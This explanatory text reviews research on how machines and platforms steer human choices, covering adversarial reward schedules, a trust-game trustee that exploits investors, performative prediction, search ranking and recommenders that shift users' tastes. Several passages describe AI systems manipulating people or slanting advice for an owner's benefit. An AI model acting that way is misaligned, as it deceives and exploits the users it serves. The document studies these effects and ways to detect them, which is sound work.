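Experiments on people are slow, and a steering system may need hundreds of thousands of attempts to learn. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, therefore trained one system to imitate people and another to steer the imitation. Their main game was the one for which Dan and Loewenstein had simulated reward schedules. Players chose 100 times between two squares on a screen, and the researchers wanted them to prefer one square, the target. Each square had exactly 25 rewards, each a smiley face worth one cent. A reward counted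 towards the 25 even if the player picked the other square and so never saw the smiley face.

The imitation was a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of the game so far. It learned to predict a player's next choice from the records of 484 people who had played under ordinary schedules. Dezfouli and colleagues then stopped training the imitation and let the steering system play against it. The steering system learned by trial and error, scoring a point whenever the imitation chose the target.

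Finally, 157 new people played. After each choice, the imitation updated its summary of that player, and the steering system used the summary to place the next rewards. The players chose the target 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if they had no preference between two equally rewarded squares.

Simulated games show some of the tactics. In one, the system first rewarded the target repeatedly. Once the player had settled on it, the system placed the other square's rewards where the player was unlikely to find them, and rewarded the target only occasionally, to save rewards for later. If the player strayed, the system briefly rewarded the target more often. Another simulated player tended to try the other square, find nothing and go straight back, so the system put a reward on the other square immediately after each visit. Players could still pick either square,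 but the rewards they found gave them a badly unrepresentative picture of the two.

The steering worked better on the imitation than on people, with the imitation choosing the target 76.4 per cent of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the new players may have differed from the people whose records trained the imitation. They also describe a more general problem, which is that the imitation learned from ordinary schedules and may predict choices poorly under the unusual ones that a steering system produces. The search for effective tactics probably makes this worse, because some of the tactics it finds will exploit the imitation's mistakes rather than real human weaknesses, and those won't work on people. The loss was fairly small in this game, but it could be much larger in a setting where the imitation can make more kinds of mistakes.

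The tactics also depended heavily on the kind of player. The system trained to steer people got Q-learning, the mathematical model behind Dan and Loewenstein's simulated chooser, to pick the target option only 55.2 per cent of the time. A system trained to steer Q-learning got 58.1 per cent from the model that imitated people. As in the earlier simulations, training for the wrong kind of chooser removed most of the effect. The 2020 model of people had at most ten internal units and learned a single game, so broader models of human choice such as Centaur could be much better for training these systems.

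### Errors, trust and fairness

Dezfouli and colleagues repeated the procedure with two other games. One tested response inhibition, the ability to hold back an action. Players had to press the space bar when, say, an orange circle appeared but not when a blue triangle did, and 90 per cent of the 350 trials were circles. The system could decide only when the triangles came, and it received no information about the individual player. It spread them through the game but put more towards the end, when players were more likely to make mistakes. The 139 players made 11.7 errors on average, almost a quarter more than the 9.5 made when the triangles came at random.

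In the trust game, an investor receives 20 units in each of ten rounds and can send any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much to return. People played the investor and the machine played the trustee. A version trained to earn as much as possible made large repayments at first, cut them sharply once investors trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more from its 209 investors than a trustee that repaid at random.

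The researchers also trained a version of the exploitative system to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. Changing the score this way was enough to narrow the gap when 155 people played against it. The machine still had to influence investors, because anyone who sends fewer than 5 units keeps more than the trustee can end up with, so it started with generous repayments to encourage larger investments.

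The machine in these games controlled what people earned or saw, and never gave advice. So these experiments are better evidence about platforms that decide when users get likes, matches or bonuses than about an assistant that recommends a job.

### Does a mathematical model steer better than psychology?

The 70 per cent result doesn't show how much the neural networks contributed, because a sensible schedule written by hand might do nearly as well. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) reports the results of the Choice Engineering Competition, which allow a rough comparison. The competition used the same game, with 3,521 people recruited online. Research teams could enter a fixed schedule, identical for every player, or a program that adapted to each player's choices. Some teams optimised their entries with a quantitative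 model of choice, which the organisers call choice engineering. Others relied on psychological principles, such as the strong influence of first impressions.

The best fixed schedule came from a model called CATIE, short for Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration. It combines several tendencies, including repeating a choice and trying something else. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), this schedule significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning and those based on intuition alone. The organisers concluded that quantitative models are ready for use in engineering behaviour.

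The margin over the best psychological schedule seems to have been slim. *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the entrants, reports that his team's best fixed schedule drew about 64 per cent of choices to the target, which was not significantly different from the winner's result. The schedule put the target's rewards early and hid or delayed the others. The winner's figure was probably about 65 per cent, judging by the comparisons in Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem's *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (2025).

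The same team's adaptive program, RaCaS, also drew on psychology and beat every other entry, fixed or adaptive. Colleagues testing the team's schedules had repeatedly said that they had worked out the logic, so the designers gave RaCaS a pattern for players to discover. It rewarded every second choice of the target at first, then every third, and later every fifth. If a player tried the other option, the pattern stopped until the player returned to the target. Its 262 players chose the target 69.8 per cent of the time.

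So a team with a good idea about patterns roughly equalled the 70 per cent that Dezfouli and colleagues got with two neural networks, although nobody tested the two systems side by side. The results from the fixed schedules suggest that about 15 of the 20 percentage points above chance could be gained without any information about the individual player. Adapting to the player added around five, and some of those may have come from the patterns.

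The steering cost the players money. Under RaCaS they found about 25 of the 50 rewards, no more than they would have found by choosing at random. Players under the other schedules averaged about 29 or 30.

### Detecting a schedule that steers

A player cannot easily notice such a schedule, because each result looks ordinary. George, Iyer and colleagues, in *Attractor Inversion*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, propose a way to detect steering from records of behaviour. They fit a neural network with only four internal units to people's choices in the two-option game and the game with triangles, then calculate the network's fixed points. A fixed point is the preference at which the network would settle if the same event, such as choosing one option and getting nothing, kept repeating.

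Under a steering schedule, the fixed point for an unrewarded choice moved from −0.24 to 1.11, so the preference reversed. George and colleagues report in a companion abstract that the fixed points for rewarded choices did not shift significantly. This fits the tactic of rewarding the target choice only occasionally, which works only if players learn to tolerate disappointment when they choose it. An auditor could fit the same network to each user's records and flag anyone whose fixed point had drifted outside the normal range.

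An auditor would have no obvious source for the normal range. In the laboratory, other people had played under ordinary schedules, but a platform's users may never have experienced any schedule except the platform's own.

The method could also help someone who wanted to steer choices. A player's fixed points under ordinary conditions correlated at −0.60 with that player's susceptibility, and the 36 per cent who resisted tended to have no strong preference initially. If this holds outside the laboratory, the assistant's owner would know who will respond, which was the information missing in the example of the four nurses.

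### How much do nudges change outside the laboratory?

Players in these games had almost no information except what the machine showed or paid them, and only small sums were at stake. A nurse choosing a job has much more at stake, and she can ask friends and look elsewhere. Field trials of nudges better indicate how far people can be steered in conditions like hers, though most of them deliver a few messages rather than a hundred rounds of feedback.

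Many governments now have "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural science to public services. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) analysed 126 randomised trials, involving 23 million people, from the complete records of two of the largest units in the United States. In a typical trial, an agency rewrote a letter or email to encourage people to do something, such as get a vaccination. On average, the nudges raised the share who did it by 1.4 percentage points. In comparable trials published in academic journals, the average was 8.7 points.

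DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of this gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. In the working-paper version, DellaVigna and Linos (2020), the median nudge had 484 participants in the academic trials, enough to reliably detect only effects of at least 6.3 points, and 10,006 in the government trials, enough to detect effects of 0.8 points. If researchers with small samples mostly write up statistically significant results, the published effects have to be large, whatever the true ones are. The working paper estimates that an academic trial with no significant result had only about a one in ten chance of being written up and published. Most of the remaining gap comes from differences between the nudges, since academics more often worked with people face to face.

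A similar dispute concerns a review by Mertens and colleagues. According to *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, the review pooled over 440 effects from more than 200 studies. The average effect was 0.43 standard deviations, a respectable size in psychology. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, using a method that estimates how many unsuccessful studies are missing and how much small studies exaggerate the effect. The average fell to 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14.

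Maier and colleagues' data fit a small average effect about as well as no effect, and nearly every category of nudge showed signs that some nudges worked better than others. So despite its title, their paper did not show that nudges never work. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) gave their own response to the review a more cautious title, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*.

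The government trials and the corrected review agree well. Without a nudge, an average of 17.2 per cent of people in the government trials did what the agency wanted, and nudges raised that to 18.6 per cent. A standard conversion turns this into an effect of about 0.05 standard deviations, very close to the corrected review's 0.04. The government figure is better evidence that the average effect is above zero, because it comes from a complete record and doesn't depend on guessing what is missing. The effect is also large enough to be useful, since an owner who could move 1.4 per cent of a million nurses would gain 14,000 recruits for almost nothing.

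Neither figure is strong evidence about the more powerful tools of Ana's assistant. DellaVigna and Linos left out changes to defaults, which tend to have larger effects and which the nudge units could rarely make. Maier and colleagues found an average effect of zero for nudges that provide information, but 0.12 for those that change the structure of a choice, with a range from 0 to 0.43. An assistant that orders the list and fills in the form changes the structure of the choice, and the evidence on nudges of that kind is the least settled.

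### Letting a model choose each person's nudge

If a nudge works on some people and not on others, a model that matched nudges to people could beat these averages. To test this, researchers have to compare the model's choices with the same nudges sent at random. A comparison with people who got no nudge would credit the model with whatever any nudge achieves. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, a 60-day trial of messages encouraging exercise, has the right design. Besides a group without nudges, it had three groups whose messages all came from one library. For one group, chance picked the message and the time of day. For another, a fixed rule used each person's survey answers about what kept them from exercising, and for the last, an algorithm learned from the results as it went along. (Whether a chatbot persuades better when it writes its own arguments for each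 person is a separate question.)

Researchers can also use an old trial to estimate how well a model would have chosen. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) does this with a pharmacy chain's trial of 22 texts encouraging 680,000 patients to get a flu vaccination. A model trained on the results predicted highly significant gains from sending each patient the text that seemed best for them. When the researchers checked this policy against what patients had done, they could not confirm any improvement.

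If all 22 texts worked equally well for a certain type of patient, their estimated effects would still differ by chance, and the text with the highest estimate would look better than the rest. A model that picks the text with the highest estimate for every type of patient therefore counts thousands of chance overestimates as gains. The steering system of Dezfouli and colleagues faced a similar risk when it searched for whatever changed the choices of a model imitating people.

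However, a method that also considers how confident one can be in each policy did find some that achieved significant improvements in the flu data. These policies were highly personalised, and no text went to more than 9 per cent of patients. But they also sent almost everyone a message, so some of the gain may have come from that rather than from matching texts to patients.

In *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (2026), researchers emailed personalised recommendations to applicants for New York's public high schools. Applicants appear to have added recommended programmes to their lists without dropping similar ones, although this result was not significant in every analysis. The researchers found no evidence that the effect differed between kinds of applicant, but the trial was too small to detect such differences.

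Most trials are too small to show whether a nudge works better on some people than on others. The margin of error for the difference in effect between two halves of a sample is twice that for the average effect. A trial therefore needs four times as many people to detect a difference as large as the average effect, and sixteen times as many to detect a difference half as large. A government trial that needs 10,000 people to detect a nudge's average effect would need 160,000 to detect the smaller difference. Few public bodies can run trials of that size, but a large platform has that many users every day.

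## What happens when people react to predictions about themselves?

The players and students in the steering experiments never learned what anyone expected them to do. People who learn of a prediction about themselves can defy it, which raises the question of whether a public prediction of human behaviour can be correct.

Suppose Ana has narrowed her list to the clinic and the health centre, and has resolved to choose whichever one her assistant doesn't predict. The assistant can't make a correct *public* prediction, meaning one she hears before choosing, however much data it has. But someone who knows about her resolve and hears the assistant's prediction can still make a correct *private* one, which she doesn't hear.

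Defiance does not protect her from steering either. An owner who knows she defies predictions can get her to go to the clinic by announcing that she will go to the health centre. Asimov's Machines similarly allowed for executives who disobeyed them.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern raised a similar objection to economic forecasting in 1928. He argued, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction* (2023), that any forecast published with enough authority and reach would change the economic activity it was meant to predict, and so invalidate itself. He thought this set social forecasts apart from forecasts of natural events.

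### Forecasts that come true because people hear them

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, also in 1954, argued that a forecaster can allow for the public's reaction in advance, provided that small changes in the forecast produce only small changes in the outcome. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices, and Simon studied election forecasts.

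Suppose a newspaper forecasts that a share p of voters will back a candidate. Some voters like to join the winning side, so the share who actually back her is

R(p) = 0.4 + 0.3p

If the newspaper publishes a forecast of 50 per cent, she gets 55 per cent, and if it publishes 80, she gets 64. The forecast, p, comes true only if p = 0.4 + 0.3p, which gives p = 0.4/0.7, or about 57 per cent.

Whatever formula links the result to the forecast, some forecast will come true as long as the result doesn't jump as the forecast changes. If the newspaper forecasts 0 per cent, the result can't be lower than the forecast, and if it forecasts 100 per cent, the result can't be higher. As the forecast rises from 0 to 100 per cent, the result minus the forecast goes from positive or zero to negative or zero, so without jumps it must equal zero at some point. This also works when voters favour the underdog.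 If the result is 0.7 − 0.3p, where p is the forecast, a forecast of about 54 per cent comes true.

A forecast that comes true may still have changed the result. Suppose a candidate would have won 50 per cent of the vote without any published forecast, but wins 57 per cent after a newspaper predicts that figure. The newspaper looks accurate, although its forecast gained her seven points. Sometimes more than one forecast could come true. If customers withdraw their savings whenever they expect others to do so, a forecast of a bank run and a forecast of calm may both be self-fulfilling, and a trusted forecaster can bring about either outcome by predicting it.

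The argument fails for the determined contrarian because her response changes abruptly. Announcing a percentage instead of a definite choice would help if her chance of taking the clinic job varied smoothly with the announced chance, but not if she always takes the job when the announced chance is below 50 per cent and always refuses it otherwise. A large electorate can respond almost smoothly even if every voter has a threshold, because the thresholds differ.

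Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole response, including how far people believe the forecast. If voters in the example trusted the newspaper less and the true response were 0.4 + 0.2p, a forecast of 57 per cent would lead to about 51 per cent, and the correct forecast would be 50 per cent.

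In Palacio-Vera's own model, people revise their expectations after each error. They can be "trackers", who, like the bank's customers, do what they expect others to do, or "hermits", who do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a road they expect to be busy. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how much people believe it. When everyone is a tracker, the main obstacle to a correct public forecast is the forecaster's credibility.

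A correct public forecast is less certain to exist in more complicated settings. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a model of a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct forecast may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data.

### What happens when a company keeps retraining its model?

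A *performative prediction* changes what it predicts once someone publishes it or acts on it. For example, a bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. While a newspaper publishes one forecast for everyone, a platform may make a separate prediction about each user, act on it, collect the results and retrain its model. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out the mathematics of this loop in *Performative Prediction*.

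In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed source, and the best model is the one with the smallest average error on them. Perdomo and colleagues let the source depend on the model in use. If θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying it. There are now two ways for a model to be good:

- A *stable* model has the smallest error on the data that its own deployment produces. Retraining on those data would return the same model.
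- An *optimal* model has the smallest error after deployment, when every rival is judged on the data that the rival itself would produce.

Their example is a biased coin, but it works equally well with nurses. Suppose there are equal numbers of city and rural nurses, and that without any forecast, 60 per cent of the city nurses and 40 per cent of the rural nurses would take the clinic job. The assistant tells each nurse how likely she is to take it. Her actual chance then rises by 0.3 percentage points for every point the forecast is above 50 per cent, and falls by 0.3 points for every point it is below.

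A model trained on old records forecasts that 60 per cent of city nurses will take a job. The nurses see the forecast, and 63 per cent take the job. The owner retrains the model, the nurses see the new forecast of 63 per cent, and 63.9 per cent take the job. After a few more rounds the model is stable, with a forecast of about 64.3 per cent that matches the outcome.

The stable model isn't optimal, though. Suppose the owner scores each forecast by its squared distance from what the nurse does, counting 1 if she takes the job and 0 if she doesn't. The stable model's average error is 0.230. If city nurses were instead given a forecast of 75 per cent and rural nurses 25 per cent, only 67.5 per cent of the city nurses would take the job, along with 32.5 per cent of the rural ones, but the average error would fall to 0.225. These forecasts are exaggerated, but they push both groups' choices further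 from fifty-fifty, which makes them easier to predict.

Even this small improvement can give a company interested only in accuracy a reason to change people's behaviour. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore separate *learning*, fitting current behaviour better, from *steering*, changing behaviour so that it is easier or more profitable to predict. Retraining alone won't generally lead a company to the optimal model, because its data show only how people react to the models it has already deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, since the data it generates never contradict it. The owner would have to try 75 per cent on some nurses to find out whether it works better.

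Retraining settles down if people don't react too strongly. In the example, each round leaves 0.3 of the previous distance to the stable forecast. For models in general, Perdomo and colleagues proved that

distance after k rounds ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵏ × distance at the start

Here ε measures how far the data can shift when the model changes by a given amount. γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around the best-fitting model, so when γ is large, nearby models fit noticeably worse. β limits how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the error. If ε is smaller than γ/β, the bracket is below 1 and retraining converges to a single stable model.

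Retraining may not settle on a stable forecast when reactions are stronger. If each point of forecast moved the nurses by 1.2 points, the forecast for city nurses would climb from 60 to 72 to 86 per cent, and then to 100. Perdomo and colleagues also give an example equivalent to the determined contrarian. The outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 for ever. The least bad forecast is one half, which is always wrong by one half.

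*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, stresses that the guarantee no longer holds if any of the theorem's three conditions fails. Large neural networks generally violate the condition on curvature. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe later work that weakens this condition for cases in which people react only to the predictions. Similar loops arise when developers train language models on text that earlier models wrote. According to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), a model trained this way can degenerate, for example by losing some of the variety in the original text, but fresh or accumulated real data can stabilise the training.

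These theorems show what happens if people react to predictions with a given strength, but not how strongly people do react. Perdomo and colleagues tested theirs on real financial histories from a credit data set, but they simulated how people would respond to the lender's model.

### How far can a platform move its users?

It is often impossible to tell from ordinary records how strongly people react to a forecast. If a model always gives the same forecast to people with the same record, nobody can tell whether the forecast or something in the record led to their behavior. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention an early-warning system for school dropouts in Wisconsin. If it works, teachers help the pupils it flags and fewer of them drop out, which makes the forecasts less accurate. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would then judge the system a failure, even though it had helped pupils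 stay in school.

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a direct measure of how far a firm can move its users. Let z(u) be what user u does now, and z_f(u) what the same user would do if the firm took action f, such as changing its ranking. *Performative power* is

P = the maximum, over all actions f, of the average over users of the expected distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

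The investigator chooses which users, actions and behaviour to consider. Because the definition takes the maximum over actions, an experiment on any single action gives a lower limit on performative power. Distance is never negative, so movements in opposite directions don't cancel. For example, the late-evening message to the four nurses had no average effect but changed two of their decisions, so the owner's performative power is at least 0.5.

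In a simple economic model, Hardt and colleagues found that performative power is greatest when a monopoly can personalise its decisions. Competition and outside options reduce it, and two firms offering perfect substitutes are enough to bring it to zero. Hardt and colleagues also proved that performative power limits how much more a firm can gain by steering its users than by only learning about them, so a firm with none can only adapt to how its users already behave. But real services are rarely perfect substitutes, and Ana can't easily move three years of records to a rival assistant.

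*An engine not a camera*, by Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, reports a measurement from web search. Its example was the case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results. The researchers wrote a browser extension that chose an arrangement of the results page at random for each search and applied it before the user saw the page. From September 2023 to January 2024, 85 volunteers used the extension in their everyday searches. After cleaning, the data contained 45,625 clicks, nearly all on Google.

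Google's first result normally drew 43 per cent of clicks. When the extension swapped it with the second, its share fell to 24 per cent. Swapping it with the third lowered its share by 27 percentage points. In searches where Google showed a shopping box, moving the first result down one place, together with the box and advertisements, reduced its clicks by 66 per cent. The result itself also mattered, since Google's original first result drew more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when moved there.

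The 85 volunteers were personal contacts of the research team, so they don't represent all users. However, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that the Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain when a result was moved down two places. The 19-point drop from a single swap is far larger than the 1.4-point average effect of the government nudges, but the difference probably has more to do with the task than with Google. A searcher usually wants to click on something and may have no preference among similar links, whereas the nudge units were asking people to do things that most of them would not otherwise have done.

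It is also easier to change what people click on than what they think of it. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) found that people were more likely to click on accurate results near the top of the page, but did not rate those results as more trustworthy. If choosing a job works similarly, the order of the list will affect which description Ana opens first much more than what she thinks of it.

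### Can a recommender change what people want?

So far, the system has changed what Ana does but not what she wants. A *recommender system*, the software that selects the items in a feed, might also change what she likes. Doing so can raise its score if the score depends on her behaviour over a long period.

Suppose Ana watches cookery videos for 30 minutes a day. If the feed shows her celebrity quarrels instead, she watches for only 10 minutes a day at first, but after ten days she has come to like them and watches for 50. Over the first ten days, she would watch 300 minutes of cookery or 100 minutes of quarrels. Over a hundred days, she would watch 3,000 minutes of cookery or 4,600 minutes of quarrels. A system scored on the next video will therefore show her cookery, but one scored on a hundred days of viewing will do better by changing her taste. As with the messages after rent day, this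 can happen without anyone intending it.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea on simulated users. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, and users drifted towards tastes that they expected the feed to satisfy. In certain regions of the circle they chose less randomly, so a recommender that could move them there would get more engagement. One recommender learned to maximise immediate engagement and another long-run engagement. A third also aimed at long-run engagement, but its score gave equal weight to how well its choices suited two other sets of tastes: the users' original ones and those they would have developed with a random feed. Carroll and colleagues used the latter as a rough stand-in for natural change.

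| Recommender | Value by current tastes | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term with the broader score | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by concentrating users' tastes in one region, but what it showed them had negative value when judged by their original tastes. The short-term recommender shifted tastes in the same direction, but less. Using the broader score largely prevented the shift, with about 30 per cent less engagement than the long-term recommender got.

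Carroll and colleagues also trained a model on the simulated users' recorded choices to estimate such shifts before deployment. The model underestimated the damage done by the unrestricted long-term recommender but still ranked that recommender below the restricted one. A platform could in principle check a new algorithm this way, though it would first need a good model of how real users' tastes change.

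The simulation shows that the incentive can produce this behaviour, but not how often it does so in practice. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built an environment in which changing users' tastes would be rewarded, and they acknowledge that real users are more complicated. Long-term scoring is also not always worse than short-term scoring. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that platforms originally became interested in long-term measures partly to reduce clickbait, which gets an immediate click but annoys people later. The same paper warns that systems scored on short-term behaviour may not be safe either. If engineers repeatedly retrain and adjust these systems, keeping whichever version earns the most, that selection may favour manipulative strategies even though no single system plans ahead.

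When a system can change people's tastes, it is also unclear what a well-behaved system should aim at. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the standard mathematical model of an AI system's decisions, in which one fixed function scores every outcome. In the extended model, a person's scoring function can change, and the system's actions can affect which one she holds. Ana would score the same evening differently depending on whether she liked cookery or quarrels. A system that always serves her current tastes can gain by replacing them with ones that are easier to satisfy, and the paper shows that existing methods for aligning AI with human preferences may reward such questionable influence. A system that served only her original tastes would avoid this, but it would also count it as a loss if she came to love opera.

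### What have experiments on real feeds found?

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders change people's preferences in undesirable ways in practice. Field experiments have since measured related effects, mostly by changing people's feeds and asking about their politics.

Experiments that changed people's social media feeds have had different effects on political attitudes. During the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds in place of algorithmic ones. They reported in 2023 that these users spent much less time on the platforms, but that their political attitudes did not change significantly over three months. In 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported a more targeted experiment. For ten days during the 2024 campaign, they used a browser extension to re-rank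 posts on X so that people saw more or less content hostile to the other party or to democratic norms. This changed people's feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

Germain Gauthier and colleagues published a seven-week experiment on X in 2026. Switching people from a chronological to an algorithmic feed increased their engagement and moved some of their political opinions in a conservative direction, though not their party allegiance. Switching people the other way had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. The data about what those users wanted to see therefore partly reflected what the algorithm had shown them before.

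These experiments are good evidence that a feed can change some attitudes, at least modestly. They don't test whether a recommender learns to change people's tastes because this increases engagement. To test this, a platform would have to assign users at random to recommenders trained for short-term or long-term engagement, then measure their tastes outside the feed. Outside researchers can't do this with a browser extension, which only rearranges what the platform's algorithm has selected.

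## How much do people defer to a machine they think knows better?

A feed steers people mainly through what it shows them, whereas an adviser makes a recommendation that people can compare with their own view before deciding how far to follow it. They may follow it for reasons other than deference. Ana, for example, might follow her assistant's recommendation merely because she is tired of thinking about jobs. Most experiments measure how far people move towards advice, and only a few give any indication of why.

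### How far should a sensible person move?

Suppose Ana guesses that the clinic job would involve 100 hours of night work a year. Her assistant, which has read the contract, estimates 160, and she settles on 130. She has moved 30 hours out of a possible 60, so her *weight of advice* is 0.5:

weight of advice = (final answer − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate) = (130 − 100) ÷ (160 − 100) = 0.5

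A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The measure works when the answers are numbers. When people choose between a few options, such as five jobs, researchers usually count how often they switch to the recommended one.

A high weight can be perfectly rational. Suppose that Ana and the assistant are each right on average, and that their errors have nothing to do with each other. Call her typical error σ₁ and the assistant's σ₂. If she gives the advice a weight of w, her final answer has an average squared error of

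(1 − w)²σ₁² + w²σ₂²

Moving towards the advice reduces the part of the error that comes from her own guess and increases the part that comes from the assistant. The total is smallest where its slope is zero, which means that −2(1 − w)σ₁² + 2wσ₂² = 0, and therefore

w = σ₁² ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂²)

If Ana is typically off by 30 hours and the assistant by 10, the best weight to put on the assistant's estimate is 900 ÷ (900 + 100) = 0.9. Her final answer will then typically be off by about 9.5 hours, slightly less than the assistant's 10, because even a poor guess adds a little information.

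People rarely move that far towards other people's advice. A review cited in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) found that they typically move about a third of the way. If Ana did the same, her typical error would be about 20 hours, twice what it could have been.

Now suppose the clinic is paying the assistant's owner, and the assistant understates the night work by 30 hours on average. This bias adds its square, 900, to the assistant's squared error, and the best weight drops to 900 ÷ 1,900, or 0.47. If Ana doesn't know about the bias and still uses 0.9, her typical error is nearly 29 hours, so the advice hardly helps her. To choose a sensible weight, she would have to know how accurate the assistant is and whether anyone has slanted it, and she usually knows neither.

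### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

For several years, researchers disagreed about whether people follow machines too little or too readily. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described *algorithm aversion*. Participants chose whether their bonus would depend on an algorithm's forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even though its forecasts were better than the humans'. People lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

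In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite, which they called *algorithm appreciation*. People gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The effect weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced professionals relied less on algorithms than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

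These findings conflict less than their names suggest, since Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes. A 2020 review by Jason Burton, Mari-Klara Stein and Tina Jensen traced aversion to several causes, including false expectations of what algorithms can do and a lack of control over the decision. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) still describes the evidence as mixed, and cites later work by Dietvorst's team showing that people resist an algorithm less if they keep some control over the final decision. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to steer people by advice, because people who receive advice still make the final decision.

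### What happens when people consult a chatbot?

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people in a university laboratory worked alone, while 238 had a chatbot, GPT-4o, beside each question. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

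People with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they adopted its answer 92.7 per cent of the time if it was right and 79.8 per cent if it was wrong.

The second figure covers only cases in which people had chosen to consult the chatbot, perhaps because they were stuck or because they trusted it. Overall, people asked for and adopted the chatbot's answer on about 42 per cent of the questions it was set to get wrong. Some would have made the same mistake unaided, since the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people naturally give.

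Comparing the two randomly assigned groups avoids both problems. People working alone got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. People with the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when it was accurate and 31.5 per cent when it wasn't. A misleading chatbot lowered scores by about 14 percentage points, which is serious but far less than 79.8 per cent might suggest. An accurate one raised them by 25 points. On average, people with a chatbot that was wrong half the time did slightly better than people working alone. They were also more confident (77 per cent compared with 65), and their confidence did not fall reliably among those who had been given more wrong answers.

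Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But the adoption rates don't measure scrutiny, because someone who reads the chatbot's explanation carefully and is convinced will give the same answer as someone who copies it.

Another of their experiments gives better evidence that people could have been more careful. Some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent in the group without payment or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers. Many people can evidently tell good advice from bad to some extent if they have a reason to try, although this group still adopted more than half of the wrong answers.

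The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it can't separate their effects. Ana has plenty at stake when she chooses a job, but she won't get feedback after each decision.

Time pressure made people less accurate, but it didn't change how much the chatbot's accuracy affected their scores. In another experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Those who used the chatbot at least twice got 71.3 per cent right when it was accurate and 12.1 per cent when it was not, a gap of about 59 percentage points. Without the time limit, the figures were 80.0 and 20.4 per cent, a gap of about 60 points. On a puzzle where the chatbot was unavailable, people got 32.6 per cent right with the limit and 46.9 per cent without it.

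### Why do people stop saying "I don't know"?

In five experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues asked 3,132 people the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong. Participants could admit ignorance by declining to answer any question.

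In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6 per cent. In a repeat with prepared wrong answers, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. In the remaining experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| How people got the AI's answer | Money at stake? | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
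|---|---|---|---|
| On request | No | 17% | 1% |
| On request | Yes | 21% | 2% |
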